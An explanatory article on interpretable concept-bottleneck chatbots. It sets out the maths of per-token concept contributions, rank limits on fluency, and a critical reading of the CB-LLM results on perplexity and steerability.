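# Interpretable autoregressive chatbots: can each token be explained through concepts without losing fluency?

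## What would it mean for a chatbot to explain each token through concepts?

Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. They write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the network condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers and uses that list to score every candidate token. Nobody assigned a meaning to any single number in the list, so an engineer can record exactly how a chatbot arrived at a word and still be unable to explain the choice in terms a person would recognise.

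Some researchers try to change this by placing a layer of concepts, units with names such as "illness" or "formal tone", between the network and its output. Each token's score is then a sum of contributions from the concepts, so a user who wonders why the model wrote "hospital" could look up how much each concept contributed. Such a model may not write as well as an ordinary one, however, and the names may not describe what produced the word.

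### From a context to a token

An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, adds one token to the text, and repeats. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this step with the context "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token from this distribution. If it draws "all", the context becomes "So long and thanks for all", and the model computes a new distribution in which "the" is the most likely token.

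Inside the model, a transformer (the network design behind most current chatbots) turns the context into a hidden state, a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, with $d$ often in the thousands. The output head, a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden state into scores. The score of a candidate token $y$, its logit, is the product of the hidden state with that token's row:

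$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y = \sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i W_{y,i}$$

A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{\sum_{v} e^{\ell_v}}$$

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at the company Guide Labs with a vocabulary of 100,281 entries.

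An ordinary chatbot already computes the logit of each token $y$ as an exact sum of thousands of terms $h_i W_{y,i}$, but the terms aren't labeled with concepts. Labeling them one at a time rarely works. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) explain in their survey of such attempts, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a single neuron often responds to diverse, seemingly unrelated inputs, because the network encodes a vast number of concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

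A chatbot is a model of this kind with further training. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. They then apply instruction tuning, which trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses, followed by alignment, which pushes its answers towards what people want from an assistant. The model still generates text in the same way. When a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the context consists of a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see) followed by the question, and the reply is the continuation. The model may give "Charles" a high probability, and "Darwin" a high probability once "Charles" is in place.

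Explaining an answer token by token means explaining the probabilities at each of these steps. If the model draws "your", which had a probability of 0.15, when "all" had 0.44, concepts can explain why "your" had that probability, but its selection in the draw was chance.

### Loss and perplexity

To compare two models as predictors of text, researchers run both over a passage that neither saw in training and look at the probability each gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability. For a passage of $N$ tokens $x^1, \dots, x^N$,

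$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and lower is better. In the textbook example, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.44 \approx 0.82$ nats if the true next token is "all" and about 2.53 nats if it is "that".

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. A loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A fixed gap in loss is therefore a fixed percentage gap in perplexity, so a model whose loss is 0.1 nats higher always has a perplexity about 10.5% higher. The comparison is fair only if both models predict the same text split into the same tokens, since a model that uses shorter tokens makes more predictions, and easier ones.

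### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and its modern form, for classifying images. They present it as the revival of a classic idea, since systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals had already predicted human-specified attributes before the answer. Ordinary neural networks soon overtook those systems in accuracy.

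A concept bottleneck model has the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the input $x$ to a short list of concept values and $f$ computes the answer from those values alone. To build one, Koh and colleagues resize a layer of an existing network so that it has one unit per concept, and add a training loss that pushes each unit to match human annotations of its concept. They tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays, grading arthritis through ten clinical variables such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. They also tried it on 11,788 photographs of birds, classifying them into 200 species through 112 attributes such as wing colour.

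On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models tested did slightly better than an ordinary network, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds, the best one did somewhat worse, misclassifying 19.9% of photographs against the ordinary network's 17.5%.

More interestingly, a person could edit a concept and watch the answer change. Replacing just two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But this depended on each unit representing the concept it was labeled with. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept annotations too little weight in training, putting the correct values into the bottleneck made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that $f$ had learned to rely on something in those units other than the named concepts.

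For the birds, $f$ was a single linear layer, and that is the version that carries over most directly to language. Let the concept layer produce an activation $a_c$ for each concept $c$, and let $w_{c,y}$ be the weight that connects concept $c$ to token $y$. The logit is then

$$\ell_y = \sum_{c} a_c \, w_{c,y}$$

and the product $a_c w_{c,y}$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to token $y$. Compared with the ordinary output head the algebra has barely changed. What has changed is that each term now belongs to a concept, which Madsen and colleagues define as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a description that tells a person what the variable stands for.

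### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three concepts and three candidate tokens, and the context is "She fell ill on the flight and, as soon as the plane landed, went straight to the". The network sets the activations to 0.8 for "illness", 0.5 for "travel" and 0.5 for "urgency". All numbers in this example are invented. Each cell in the upper part of the table shows an activation multiplied by a weight.

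| | hospital | hotel | beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| illness | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × (−1.0) = −0.8 |
| travel | 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.5 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
| urgency | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.5 | 0.5 × (−1.0) = −0.5 |
| Logit | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 69.7% | 25.6% | 4.7% |
| Logit with "illness" off | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability with "illness" off | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |

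The explanation of "hospital" is its column, ranked: illness +2.4, urgency +1.0, travel −0.5. Setting the activation of "illness" to zero removes the top row, which lowers the logit of "hospital" by 2.4 and makes "hotel" the most likely token. The same operation works on real models. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) switched off the concept "Overpriced" in a classifier of Yelp reviews, and 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive.

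The ranking can mislead because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A concept that adds the same amount to every token's logit has no effect on the probabilities, however large that amount is. "Hospital" leads "hotel" by 1.0, which is the sum of +2.0 from illness, +1.5 from urgency and −2.5 from travel. "Travel" therefore has the largest effect on the gap between the two words, although it looks negligible in the column for "hospital". Without it, the probability of "hotel" would fall sharply and that of "hospital" would rise to about 96%. Explaining why the model wrote "hospital" rather than "hotel" requires comparing both columns.

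The column did predict, before anyone changed the model, that the logit of "hospital" would fall by exactly 2.4. Madsen and colleagues base their definition of a faithful explanation on this kind of prediction. The logit change that the explanation implies must match the change that an intervention produces, within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. With an additive layer and a linear output head, the match is exact by arithmetic. The training condition may not hold, since an activation of zero, or of ten times the usual value, might be a state that never occurred during training.

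The explanation is also exact only for the last step of the computation. The table doesn't show why the network set "illness" to 0.8 rather than 0.3, because the same opaque transformer still computes that value. Madsen and colleagues state that they offer a guarantee for specified questions about an output and do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

### Built-in, post-hoc and written explanations

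The contributions in the table are a built-in explanation because the model computes the token from them, so they cannot disagree with the computation. Most work on explaining chatbots instead fits a post-hoc explanation to a finished model, without changing the model. A common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a concept from the hidden state. If a probe can detect from the hidden state that the passage concerns illness, the hidden state contains that information. But even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information to choose "hospital", or uses it at all.

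Koh and colleagues compared the two approaches on their image tasks. Linear probes on the ordinary network got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, while the concept units of the bottleneck models got 3% wrong. They point out that even when a probe does well, it is unclear how to alter the hidden state so that only that concept changes. Without testing such a change, the explanation is only suggestive.

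Madsen and colleagues extend the criticism to other post-hoc tools, including sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from a trained model's hidden states. Their company builds the alternative, so they have an interest in this criticism. They accept that post-hoc methods can work in principle, but argue that ordinary training gives no assurance that they will. If a post-hoc explanation passes an intervention test, being produced after training doesn't make it worse.

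A chatbot can also write down its reasons. Asked about the woman on the plane, it might answer that "hospital" fits because she was ill. Most users see this kind of explanation, but it is the weakest as evidence. The chatbot produces each token of the written reason by the same route from context to hidden state to draw, and nothing in standard training forces the reason to describe the computation behind the earlier word. Reasoning that a chatbot writes *before* its answer is somewhat better evidence, because it becomes part of the context and can influence what follows, but the model can still reach its answer on grounds that the text leaves out. Users can see only how plausible an explanation is, which is a problem because Feldhus and Kopf, citing half a dozen studies, conclude that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but have no guarantee of faithfulness.

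### Perplexity, usefulness and explanation

"Can it be done without losing fluency?" runs together several claims that need different evidence.

A controlled way to test the claim that a concept-based model can reach the same perplexity as an ordinary one is to train two models of the same size on the same text, one with the concept layer and one without, and compare their loss on held-out passages.

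Another claim is that the concept-based model is equally useful to its users. Perplexity is a poor guide to this because it averages over every token. Many tokens are commas, articles and word endings that almost any model predicts well, while the correctness of an answer may depend on a single name or digit. Much of a chatbot's usefulness also comes from the training after pretraining. Checking this claim therefore requires separate tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

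The remaining claim is that the named concepts account for the token, which an exact sum does not establish. Real models usually also have an unlabelled channel, a route to the output that no human labelled in advance. If most of the score comes through that channel, the decomposition is what Madsen and colleagues call "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". A label can also mislead even when the unit's contribution is numerically right, because a unit called "sports" might also carry information about gender.

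Any one of these goals is easy to reach if the others don't matter. A chatbot can match an ordinary model's perplexity if its entire hidden state passes through the unlabelled channel, but then the explanation is empty. If it can use only the three concepts in the table, the explanation is complete but the chatbot can hardly write a sentence.

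## Why might explaining tokens through concepts cost fluency?

If "illness" were the only concept in the hospital example, with weights of 3.0 for "hospital", 0.5 for "hotel" and −1.0 for "beach", a positive activation would make "hospital" the most likely word and a negative one would make "beach" the most likely. No activation would make "hotel" the most likely, however well the network computed it, because a single concept can only change the three logits in proportion to their weights, and the weight for "hotel" is between the other two.

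### Too few concepts

With $k$ concepts, the vector of logits for the whole vocabulary is a weighted sum of $k$ fixed vectors, one per concept, so it always lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace. Sun and colleagues tested their classifier on datasets including AG News, which has four classes of news articles: world, sports, business, and science and technology. These four topics are enough for sorting articles, but if they were the only concepts in a chatbot with 100,281 tokens, the model would have four adjustable numbers to set more than 100,000 logits. If each topic were either on or off, the model would have 16 possible next-token distributions and would have to use the same one after every word of a football report.

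If activations vary continuously, a model with two or more concepts and suitably arranged weights can rank any token first, but it cannot freely choose which tokens rank next. The activations would also then serve as coordinates for locating tokens, and would no longer measure how much a passage is about a concept such as sport.

The limit isn't peculiar to concept models. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved a general version for ordinary language models. Imagine a table $A$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, where each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The model's logits form a table of the same shape, the product $HW^\top$, where $H$ stacks the hidden states. The rank of this product (the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows) cannot exceed $d$, the length of the hidden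 state. Softmax ignores a constant added to a whole row, which can change the rank by at most one. It follows that

$$d < \operatorname{rank}(A) - 1 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\text{model}} \neq p_{\text{true}} \text{ for at least one context.}$$

The limit comes from the output head, so a better network for computing the hidden states doesn't raise it. If a concept model computes the logits directly from its concept activations, the limit is $k$ instead of $d$. If the concepts first combine into an ordinary hidden state, the limit is the smaller of $k$ and $d$.

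Nobody knows the rank of $A$ for English, because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues conjecture that it is very high, possibly as high as the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They point out that "korea" is likely to follow "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on American domestic history, and they expect a great many such dependencies. They also argue that a low rank would mean that people could build every meaning by adding and subtracting a few hundred basic ones, and they find no plausible candidates for these in linguistics or cognitive science. A chatbot that relied on a few hundred concepts alone would depend on such a set existing.

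Their experiments give the conjecture some support. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which removes the rank limit, and test perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, fell from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. We can't infer much about current chatbots from the size of that gain, because the models were small recurrent networks, an older design, with hidden states of a few hundred numbers. Averaging would also damage the explanation, because an average of several softmaxes is not the softmax of a sum, so the concept contributions would no longer add up to the score that determines the token's probability.

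### Enough capacity, but for the wrong content

A concept library larger than the model's hidden state removes the problem of rank, because the number of concepts need not lower the limit that the hidden state already sets. Madsen and colleagues use 33,732 known concepts (those with human-readable labels fixed before training), while the hidden state of their largest model, Steerling-8B, has 4,096 numbers.

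Nor is there a shortage of information. In the final phase of their smaller scaling experiments, up to 32 known concepts could be active at a token. Counting only which 32 are active, and ignoring how strongly, the choice can encode

$$\log_2 \binom{33{,}732}{32} \approx 364 \text{ bits},$$

whereas naming one token out of 100,281 takes $\log_2 100{,}281 \approx 16.6$ bits. Even 16 active concepts, the setting in the earlier phase of those experiments, would encode about 196 bits.

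However, a network could use this capacity for an arbitrary code. For example, it might switch on "Mediterranean cuisine" and "ranked-choice ballot counting" together whenever the next token is "the". Its predictions could then be excellent even though its explanations would be nonsense. To prevent this, designers train each concept to match its label, but this makes most of those 364 bits unavailable for predicting the next token. How many remain available depends on what the labels describe.

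The concepts in Madsen and colleagues' library cover content, tone, demographics and alignment. Content ranges from broad themes such as sports to details such as dropout regularization in recurrent networks, and a label may also describe sarcasm or step-by-step reasoning. The labels apply to chunks of text, about 150 tokens long for web pages and 256 for mathematics and code. Training rewards the model for detecting a concept somewhere in the chunk, so the concept's activation can vary from token to token, but no label indicates where it should rise or fall.

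The sentence "The striker scored a late goal against Leeds in the 87th minute" shows how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose the active concepts are "football" and "match reports". The entries below are illustrative judgements, and each word counts as one token except "87th", which counts as two.

| Next token | Help from the topics | What else the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The | almost none | a sentence is starting |
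| striker | much: "striker" beats "senator" | a noun fits here; who scored |
| scored | much: "scored" beats "voted" | a verb fits here; what happened |
| a | almost none | whether the reader already knows of the goal |
| late | little | when the goal came |
| goal | much | "a" calls for a singular noun |
| against | little | how the phrase continues |
| Leeds | some: a club is likely | which club it was |
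| in | little | how the phrase continues |
| the | almost none | a definite minute follows |
| 87 | some: a number up to about 90 | the exact minute |
| th | none | 87 takes "th", 81 would take "st" |
| minute | much | the phrase "in the 87th" |

The topics account for much of the prediction at four of the thirteen positions and narrow the choice of token at two more. They contribute little at the other seven, which count as much as the others toward perplexity. If both topics kept the same values throughout the sentence and nothing else affected the output, the model would give "th" the same probability after "The" as after "87".

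Designers could add grammatical concepts to the library. "A plural noun comes next" is as easy to understand as "football", and the algebra works the same way for both. Names and digits are harder, because a moderate number of general concepts can't determine that the opponent was Leeds and the minute was the 87th. Designers could add a concept for every name, and eventually for every token, such as "the next token is Leeds". That model would lose no fluency, but its explanation for each token would only restate the token.

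### The dilemma of the unlabelled channel

This is why designers usually add an unlabelled channel. Madsen and colleagues trace this to concept bottleneck generative models, a 2024 extension of the original design, which added unsupervised units because a fixed set of labelled concepts cannot capture everything in the input. If these units have activations $u_j$ and weights $v_{j,y}$, the logit becomes

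$$\ell_y = \sum_{c} a_c\, w_{c,y} + \sum_{j} u_j\, v_{j,y}.$$

Ideally, the labelled concepts would account for "striker" and "goal", while the unlabelled units handled "the" and "th". A user who wants to know why a chatbot brought up football would probably not mind that the unit behind "the" has no label.

The formula does not enforce that division of labour. With at least $d$ unrestricted units, the second sum can carry the entire hidden state and leave the named concepts unused. Training on next-token loss alone does not discourage this, because the loss is the same whichever units produce the prediction. In the scaling experiments of Madsen and colleagues, the model has 101,196 unknown concepts, three for each known one, and up to 128 of them can be active at a token. The choice of which 128 could encode about 1,400 bits, nearly four times the figure for the known concepts. The model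 also has a residual that neither group reconstructs.

So a wider unlabelled channel makes fluency easier to keep but leaves the named concepts with less to explain. Narrowing the channel does not simply reverse this tradeoff, because the network still has to predict articles and digits. If the channel is too small to carry that information, the network may encode it in the labelled concepts instead. A unit called "football" might then become slightly more active whenever a singular noun is due. This is concept leakage, and it is harder to notice than a large unlabelled term because every contribution still appears under a sensible name.

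Extra training objectives can help counter both failures. For example, adversarial training can strip information about the named concepts from the unlabelled layer, and randomly dropping the residual can reduce the model's dependence on it. These measures affect where information travels, but they don't provide named concepts for the information that topics leave out.

### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

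Constraining a model cannot improve its best possible fit, but it does not worsen it if one of the best-fitting models already satisfies the constraint. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument that this is often the case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calling the belief in a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth".

One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, and which requires more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well. In another project, on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By understanding the results, the team was able to correct the data and discover false assumptions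 about how it arose, which improved performance far more than changing the algorithm. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models with meaningful features.

Rudin makes the claim most firmly for structured data like this, where each column already means something. She is more cautious about computer vision, where deep learning brought major gains, and claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy. She also accepts that some application might require a black box, though she had not found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. None of that work resembles choosing among 100,000 tokens after an arbitrary passage of text. A three-rule model can match COMPAS because age and past crimes contain most of the usable information about rearrest, but the football sentence shows that a list of topics does not contain most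 of the usable information about the next word.

Her criticism of how people argue for the trade-off applies better here. She points out that anyone can manufacture a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse. The four-topic chatbot is an example. It shows that a tiny library is inadequate, but not how much fluency a chatbot with a large library and an unlabelled channel would lose.

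### Do ordinary models already learn concepts linearly?

A more direct reason to expect a low cost is that ordinary training may already arrange concepts in the way that an additive layer needs. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a theorem to this effect. They suppose that hidden, discrete concepts generate both the context $x$ and the next token $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_{c} p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c)\, p(c).$$

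Here $c$ stands for a complete setting of all the concepts at once. A model that learns to predict $y$ perfectly will, under further conditions, have a hidden state of the form

$$h(x) \approx M\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b,$$

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every possible setting $c_i$ given the context, $M$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. If this holds, the hidden state is approximately a linear function of the model's beliefs about the concepts. Changing one concept then moves the hidden state along a direction specific to that concept, and an additive concept layer would mostly make explicit what the network was doing already. The match with Madsen and colleagues' design is loose even so, since their layer adds up concept probabilities and the theorem concerns logarithms of probabilities.

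The formula for $p(x,y)$ assumes that once the concepts are known, the exact wording of the context has no further effect on the next token. But "th" follows "87" and "st" follows "81", so the concepts would have to include the last digit written. The theorem allows this because its concepts are whatever hidden variables generate text, but it doesn't guarantee that they are few or that a person would recognise them.

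The theorem assumes perfect prediction, which the softmax bottleneck may rule out. It equates the true distribution with a softmax over products of a hidden state and token weights, which is possible only if the table $A$ has a low enough rank. If Yang and colleagues are right that the rank of natural language far exceeds the length of the hidden state, this assumption fails for at least some contexts, although a good approximation might still be enough in practice.

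The remaining conditions vary in plausibility:

- The output head needs enough tokens whose weight vectors point in independent directions. This is mild, and a trained network will almost certainly satisfy it.
- Switching between any two of these tokens must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. That is believable for "the" and "of" and much less so for "penalty" and "photosynthesis", and the condition requires one more token than the hidden state has numbers, which means thousands in a large model.
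- Given the context, switching between those tokens must also make almost no difference to the log-probability of any setting of the concepts.
- The text must almost determine the concepts. Liu and colleagues write $\epsilon$ for the probability that the most likely setting is wrong given the text, and the approximation requires $\epsilon$ to approach zero. Yet they themselves note that a speaker's intent or tone may leave no visible trace in a sentence.

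They tried to check the last condition on real models by training 27 classifiers for simple concepts and normalising their outputs into a single distribution. Their stand-in for $\epsilon$, the 5% quantile of the measured uncertainty, was 0.7473, so about 95% of cases were at least that uncertain. They call this value small, which it isn't on a scale from 0 to 1, and say it does not estimate the true $\epsilon$. The measure is poor in any case, because it forces the probabilities of the 27 concepts to sum to one, although a word can be both French and plural. It remains unknown whether real text comes close to meeting the condition.

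The evidence for the theorem's consequences is better. For each of the 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues took word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as a singular noun and its plural, and computed the differences between their hidden states. They also trained a linear classifier for each concept and compared it with the difference vectors. Each classifier aligned mainly with its own concept's direction in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. The alignment held when they used separate halves of the data for the two steps. They also ran a control with shuffled labels to measure how much alignment would occur by chance.

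More than half of these concepts concern inflection or word formation, such as the relation between a verb and its "-ing" form. Ordinary networks thus seem to represent some grammatical distinctions linearly, as directions in their hidden states. People already have names for these distinctions, so grammar is a promising addition to a library of topics. But the experiment doesn't show how much of a prediction such directions could account for. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and even if one direction in it represents "plural", a model that discarded everything without a name might be unable to write the sentence about Leeds.

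## What did the first concept bottleneck chatbot show?

In *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sun, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) built a concept bottleneck model that classified texts. Sun and colleagues later built one that generates text. It has an unlabelled channel for the articles, names and digits that topics can't predict, and they added a training step to remove information about the named concepts from that channel.

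### Adding concepts to Llama3-8B

The generator is one of a family of models called CB-LLMs. It starts from Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta had pretrained. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a smaller collection of texts. The fine-tuning took about as long as it does for Llama3-8B without a concept layer.

At each position, Llama3-8B produces a hidden state as usual, and two layers take it as input in parallel. The concept layer has one neuron per named concept, and a ReLU function replaces any negative activation with zero. Sun and colleagues remove negative activations because they are ambiguous. An activation of −2 for "sports" might mean that the text isn't about sports, or that it is about the opposite of sports. The unsupervised layer contains neurons without labels. A single linear output head takes both layers as input, so each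 logit is the sum of a part from the named concepts and a part from the unsupervised neurons. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes CB-LLM as an extension of earlier hybrid designs to large language models.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate generator on each of four datasets, using the dataset's labels as the concepts. SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and Yelp Polarity (reviews of restaurants and other businesses) have two labels, positive and negative. AG News has four topics. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, has 14 types of subject, such as company, athlete, village and plant. When the AG News generator writes "striker", its explanation can attribute part of the logit to "sports". But almost all the information in the sentence that favours "striker" over "wicket" has to come from the unsupervised neurons.

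Their classifiers used far more concepts, between 208 and 476 for each dataset. ChatGPT wrote the concepts, which included "Overpriced", and a sentence-embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, scored each training text against every concept. These classifiers had no unlabelled channel. When Sun and colleagues built them on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, their accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's on all four datasets. However, a correction step had set each text's score to zero for every concept that belonged to another class, so the concept scores used in training already revealed the text's class. Without that step, accuracy was roughly 1 to 5 points below the ordinary model's. Sun and colleagues suggest using the same automatic scoring for text generation, but they don't report training a generator that way.

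### The five training terms

Each training text has one concept label, and the total loss adds five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_t + \mathcal{L}_d + \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda R(W)$$

| Term | What it rewards | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ | the labelled concept having the highest activation | Llama3-8B and the concept layer |
| Token loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ | a high probability for the true next token | Llama3-8B, both layers and the output head |
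| Detection loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ | guessing the concept from the unsupervised layer | an extra linear classifier |
| Negative entropy $\mathcal{L}_e$ | making that classifier's guesses uniform | Llama3-8B and the unsupervised layer |
| Weight penalty $R(W)$ | few and small weights from concepts to tokens | the concept part of the output head |

With only the concept loss and the token loss, the output head could predict tokens without using the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to prevent this. They train the extra classifier to predict the label from the unsupervised layer, and at the same time train that layer to make the classifier's predictions uninformative. They discard the classifier after training.

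Suppose the AG News model reads a text about football, and the classifier gives "sports" a probability of 97% and the other three topics 1% each. The detection loss is $-\ln 0.97 \approx 0.03$, so the classifier has little left to learn. The negative entropy is

$$\sum_k p_k \ln p_k \approx -0.17,$$

which is far above its minimum of $-\ln 4 \approx -1.39$. It reaches that minimum only when all four topics have a probability of 25%, so training keeps changing the unsupervised layer until the classifier can't tell the topics apart.

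If this worked perfectly and no linear classifier could do better than guessing, the unsupervised neurons would have the same average values for every topic. Because the output head is also linear, they would then add the same amount, on average, to the logit of "striker" in sports reports as in business news. They could still carry topic information, for example if only in sports reports they raised that logit where a noun should come next and lowered it everywhere else. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the classifier guessed correctly at the end of training, so it is unclear how much topic information remained.

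Hiding a topic also means hiding its details. Adversarial training discourages a neuron for "cricket" because it reveals that the text is about sports. But a generator with only four named topics has nowhere else to represent cricket, so we would expect some loss of fluency.

The pressure removes topics from the unsupervised layer but removes nothing from the concept neurons, so concept leakage remains possible, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

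The weight penalty makes explanations easier to read by connecting each concept to fewer tokens. But it applies only to weights from the named concepts, so it has the side effect of penalizing the model more for using a concept to predict a token than for using an unsupervised neuron.

### Results on four datasets

Sun and colleagues compared three models on each dataset: CB-LLM, the same model without adversarial training, and an ordinary Llama3-8B fine-tuned on the same data. Concept accuracy is the share of texts in which the most active concept neuron matches the label. The ordinary model's accuracy comes from a Llama3-8B fine-tuned to classify the texts directly. Steerability is the share of generated samples that match the concept the researchers switched on. The ratios and chance levels in the table are calculated from the other figures.

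| | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| **Perplexity of generated text** (lower is better) | | | | |
| Ordinary model | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |
| CB-LLM without adversarial training | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
| CB-LLM | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |
| Ratio of CB-LLM to ordinary model | 1.37 | 1.97 | 1.46 | 0.91 |
| **Concept accuracy** | | | | |
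| Ordinary model | 0.9692 | 0.9851 | 0.9493 | 0.9919 |
| CB-LLM without adversarial training | 0.9676 | 0.9830 | 0.9418 | 0.9934 |
| CB-LLM | 0.9638 | 0.9855 | 0.9439 | 0.9924 |
| **Steerability** | | | | |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| CB-LLM without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| CB-LLM | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Sun and colleagues claim that the generator matches the performance of ordinary models, and in their conclusion they give the difference as "within 1% gap". This is true of concept accuracy, where the largest shortfall is about half a percentage point, but not of perplexity, which is 37% higher on SST2, 46% higher on AG News and 97% higher on Yelp. Perplexity is lower only on DBpedia, by 9%.

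Adversarial training explains little of the higher perplexity, except on SST2, where it nearly doubled the figure. On the other three datasets it added between 2% and 7%. The Yelp model without it already had a perplexity of 12.39, against 6.62 for the ordinary model, so most of the difference comes from something else in the design. One possible cause, which Sun and colleagues did not test, is that the output head must learn to turn a new set of neurons into tokens. They cut the three larger datasets to 100,000 texts each, very little compared with Llama3-8B's pretraining data.

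They repeated the comparison with two other starting models, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. Dividing CB-LLM's perplexity by the ordinary model's gives these ratios:

| Starting model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 1.37 | 1.97 | 1.46 | 0.91 |
| Llama2-13B | 2.52 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.69 | 1.67 | 1.07 | 0.59 |

CB-LLM has the higher perplexity in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the median ratio is about 1.47. The Yelp result with Llama3-8B is among the worst of those ten.

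### Perplexity according to another model

Sun and colleagues calculated these perplexity figures by having CB-LLM write sentences without a prompt and measuring how well the original Llama3-8B predicted them. Held-out perplexity would instead measure how well CB-LLM predicts text written by people. The formula is the same, but here every probability comes from Llama3-8B. The score rises when CB-LLM writes text to which Llama3-8B assigns low probability, but there is no penalty for text that CB-LLM never writes.

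Measuring fluency by a judge model's perplexity can reward bland or repetitive text. For example, a Yelp generator could write "The food was great" over and over for 100 tokens. If the judge's loss were 3 nats on each of the first ten tokens and 0.05 nats on each of the remaining 90, which are now easy to predict, the average would be 0.345 nats and the perplexity about 1.4. That would be a far better score than the 6.62 for the ordinary model's reviews, even though the generator would be useless for predicting real reviews.

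The same weakness makes differences in either direction hard to interpret. The ordinary Yelp model might have scored well partly because its reviews were more repetitive. On DBpedia, where CB-LLM did better with two of the three starting models, it might have written better entries or relied more on a stock sentence such as "X is a village in Y". Sun and colleagues don't report a measure of variety or the judge's perplexity on real texts from each dataset, either of which would help to distinguish these cases. They also don't give error bars.

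Style also affects the scores, so they are comparable only within a dataset. The ordinary model's perplexity was 84.70 on SST2 and 6.62 on Yelp, although both figures came from the same Llama3-8B. SST2 consists of short, lower-case fragments of film reviews, so even a perfect imitation of them would get a high perplexity from a judge model suited to ordinary prose.

Sun and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They explain that their test differs from the usual one and that the perplexity of disfluent text can quickly rise to around 500, so they conclude that a small difference doesn't affect quality. On a logarithmic scale, CB-LLM's Yelp score is only about 16% of the way from the ordinary model's score to 500. This supports the claim that the reviews are readable, but not that they are as good as the ordinary model's. The ratio of 1.97 means that the judge gave CB-LLM's tokens,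 on geometric average, about half the probability it gave the ordinary model's, a gap of 0.68 nats per token.

Text can also break down completely at a perplexity well below 500. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) tested a related concept-based generator with a steering method that failed badly. One sample began by repeating the word "class" and continued with variations on "kids" and "special". These texts had a perplexity of about 132, and a language model that rated 20 of them found none fluent. Bing and Shao measured perplexity with a different model, GPT-2 large, so their 132 isn't directly comparable with CB-LLM's 116.22 on SST2.

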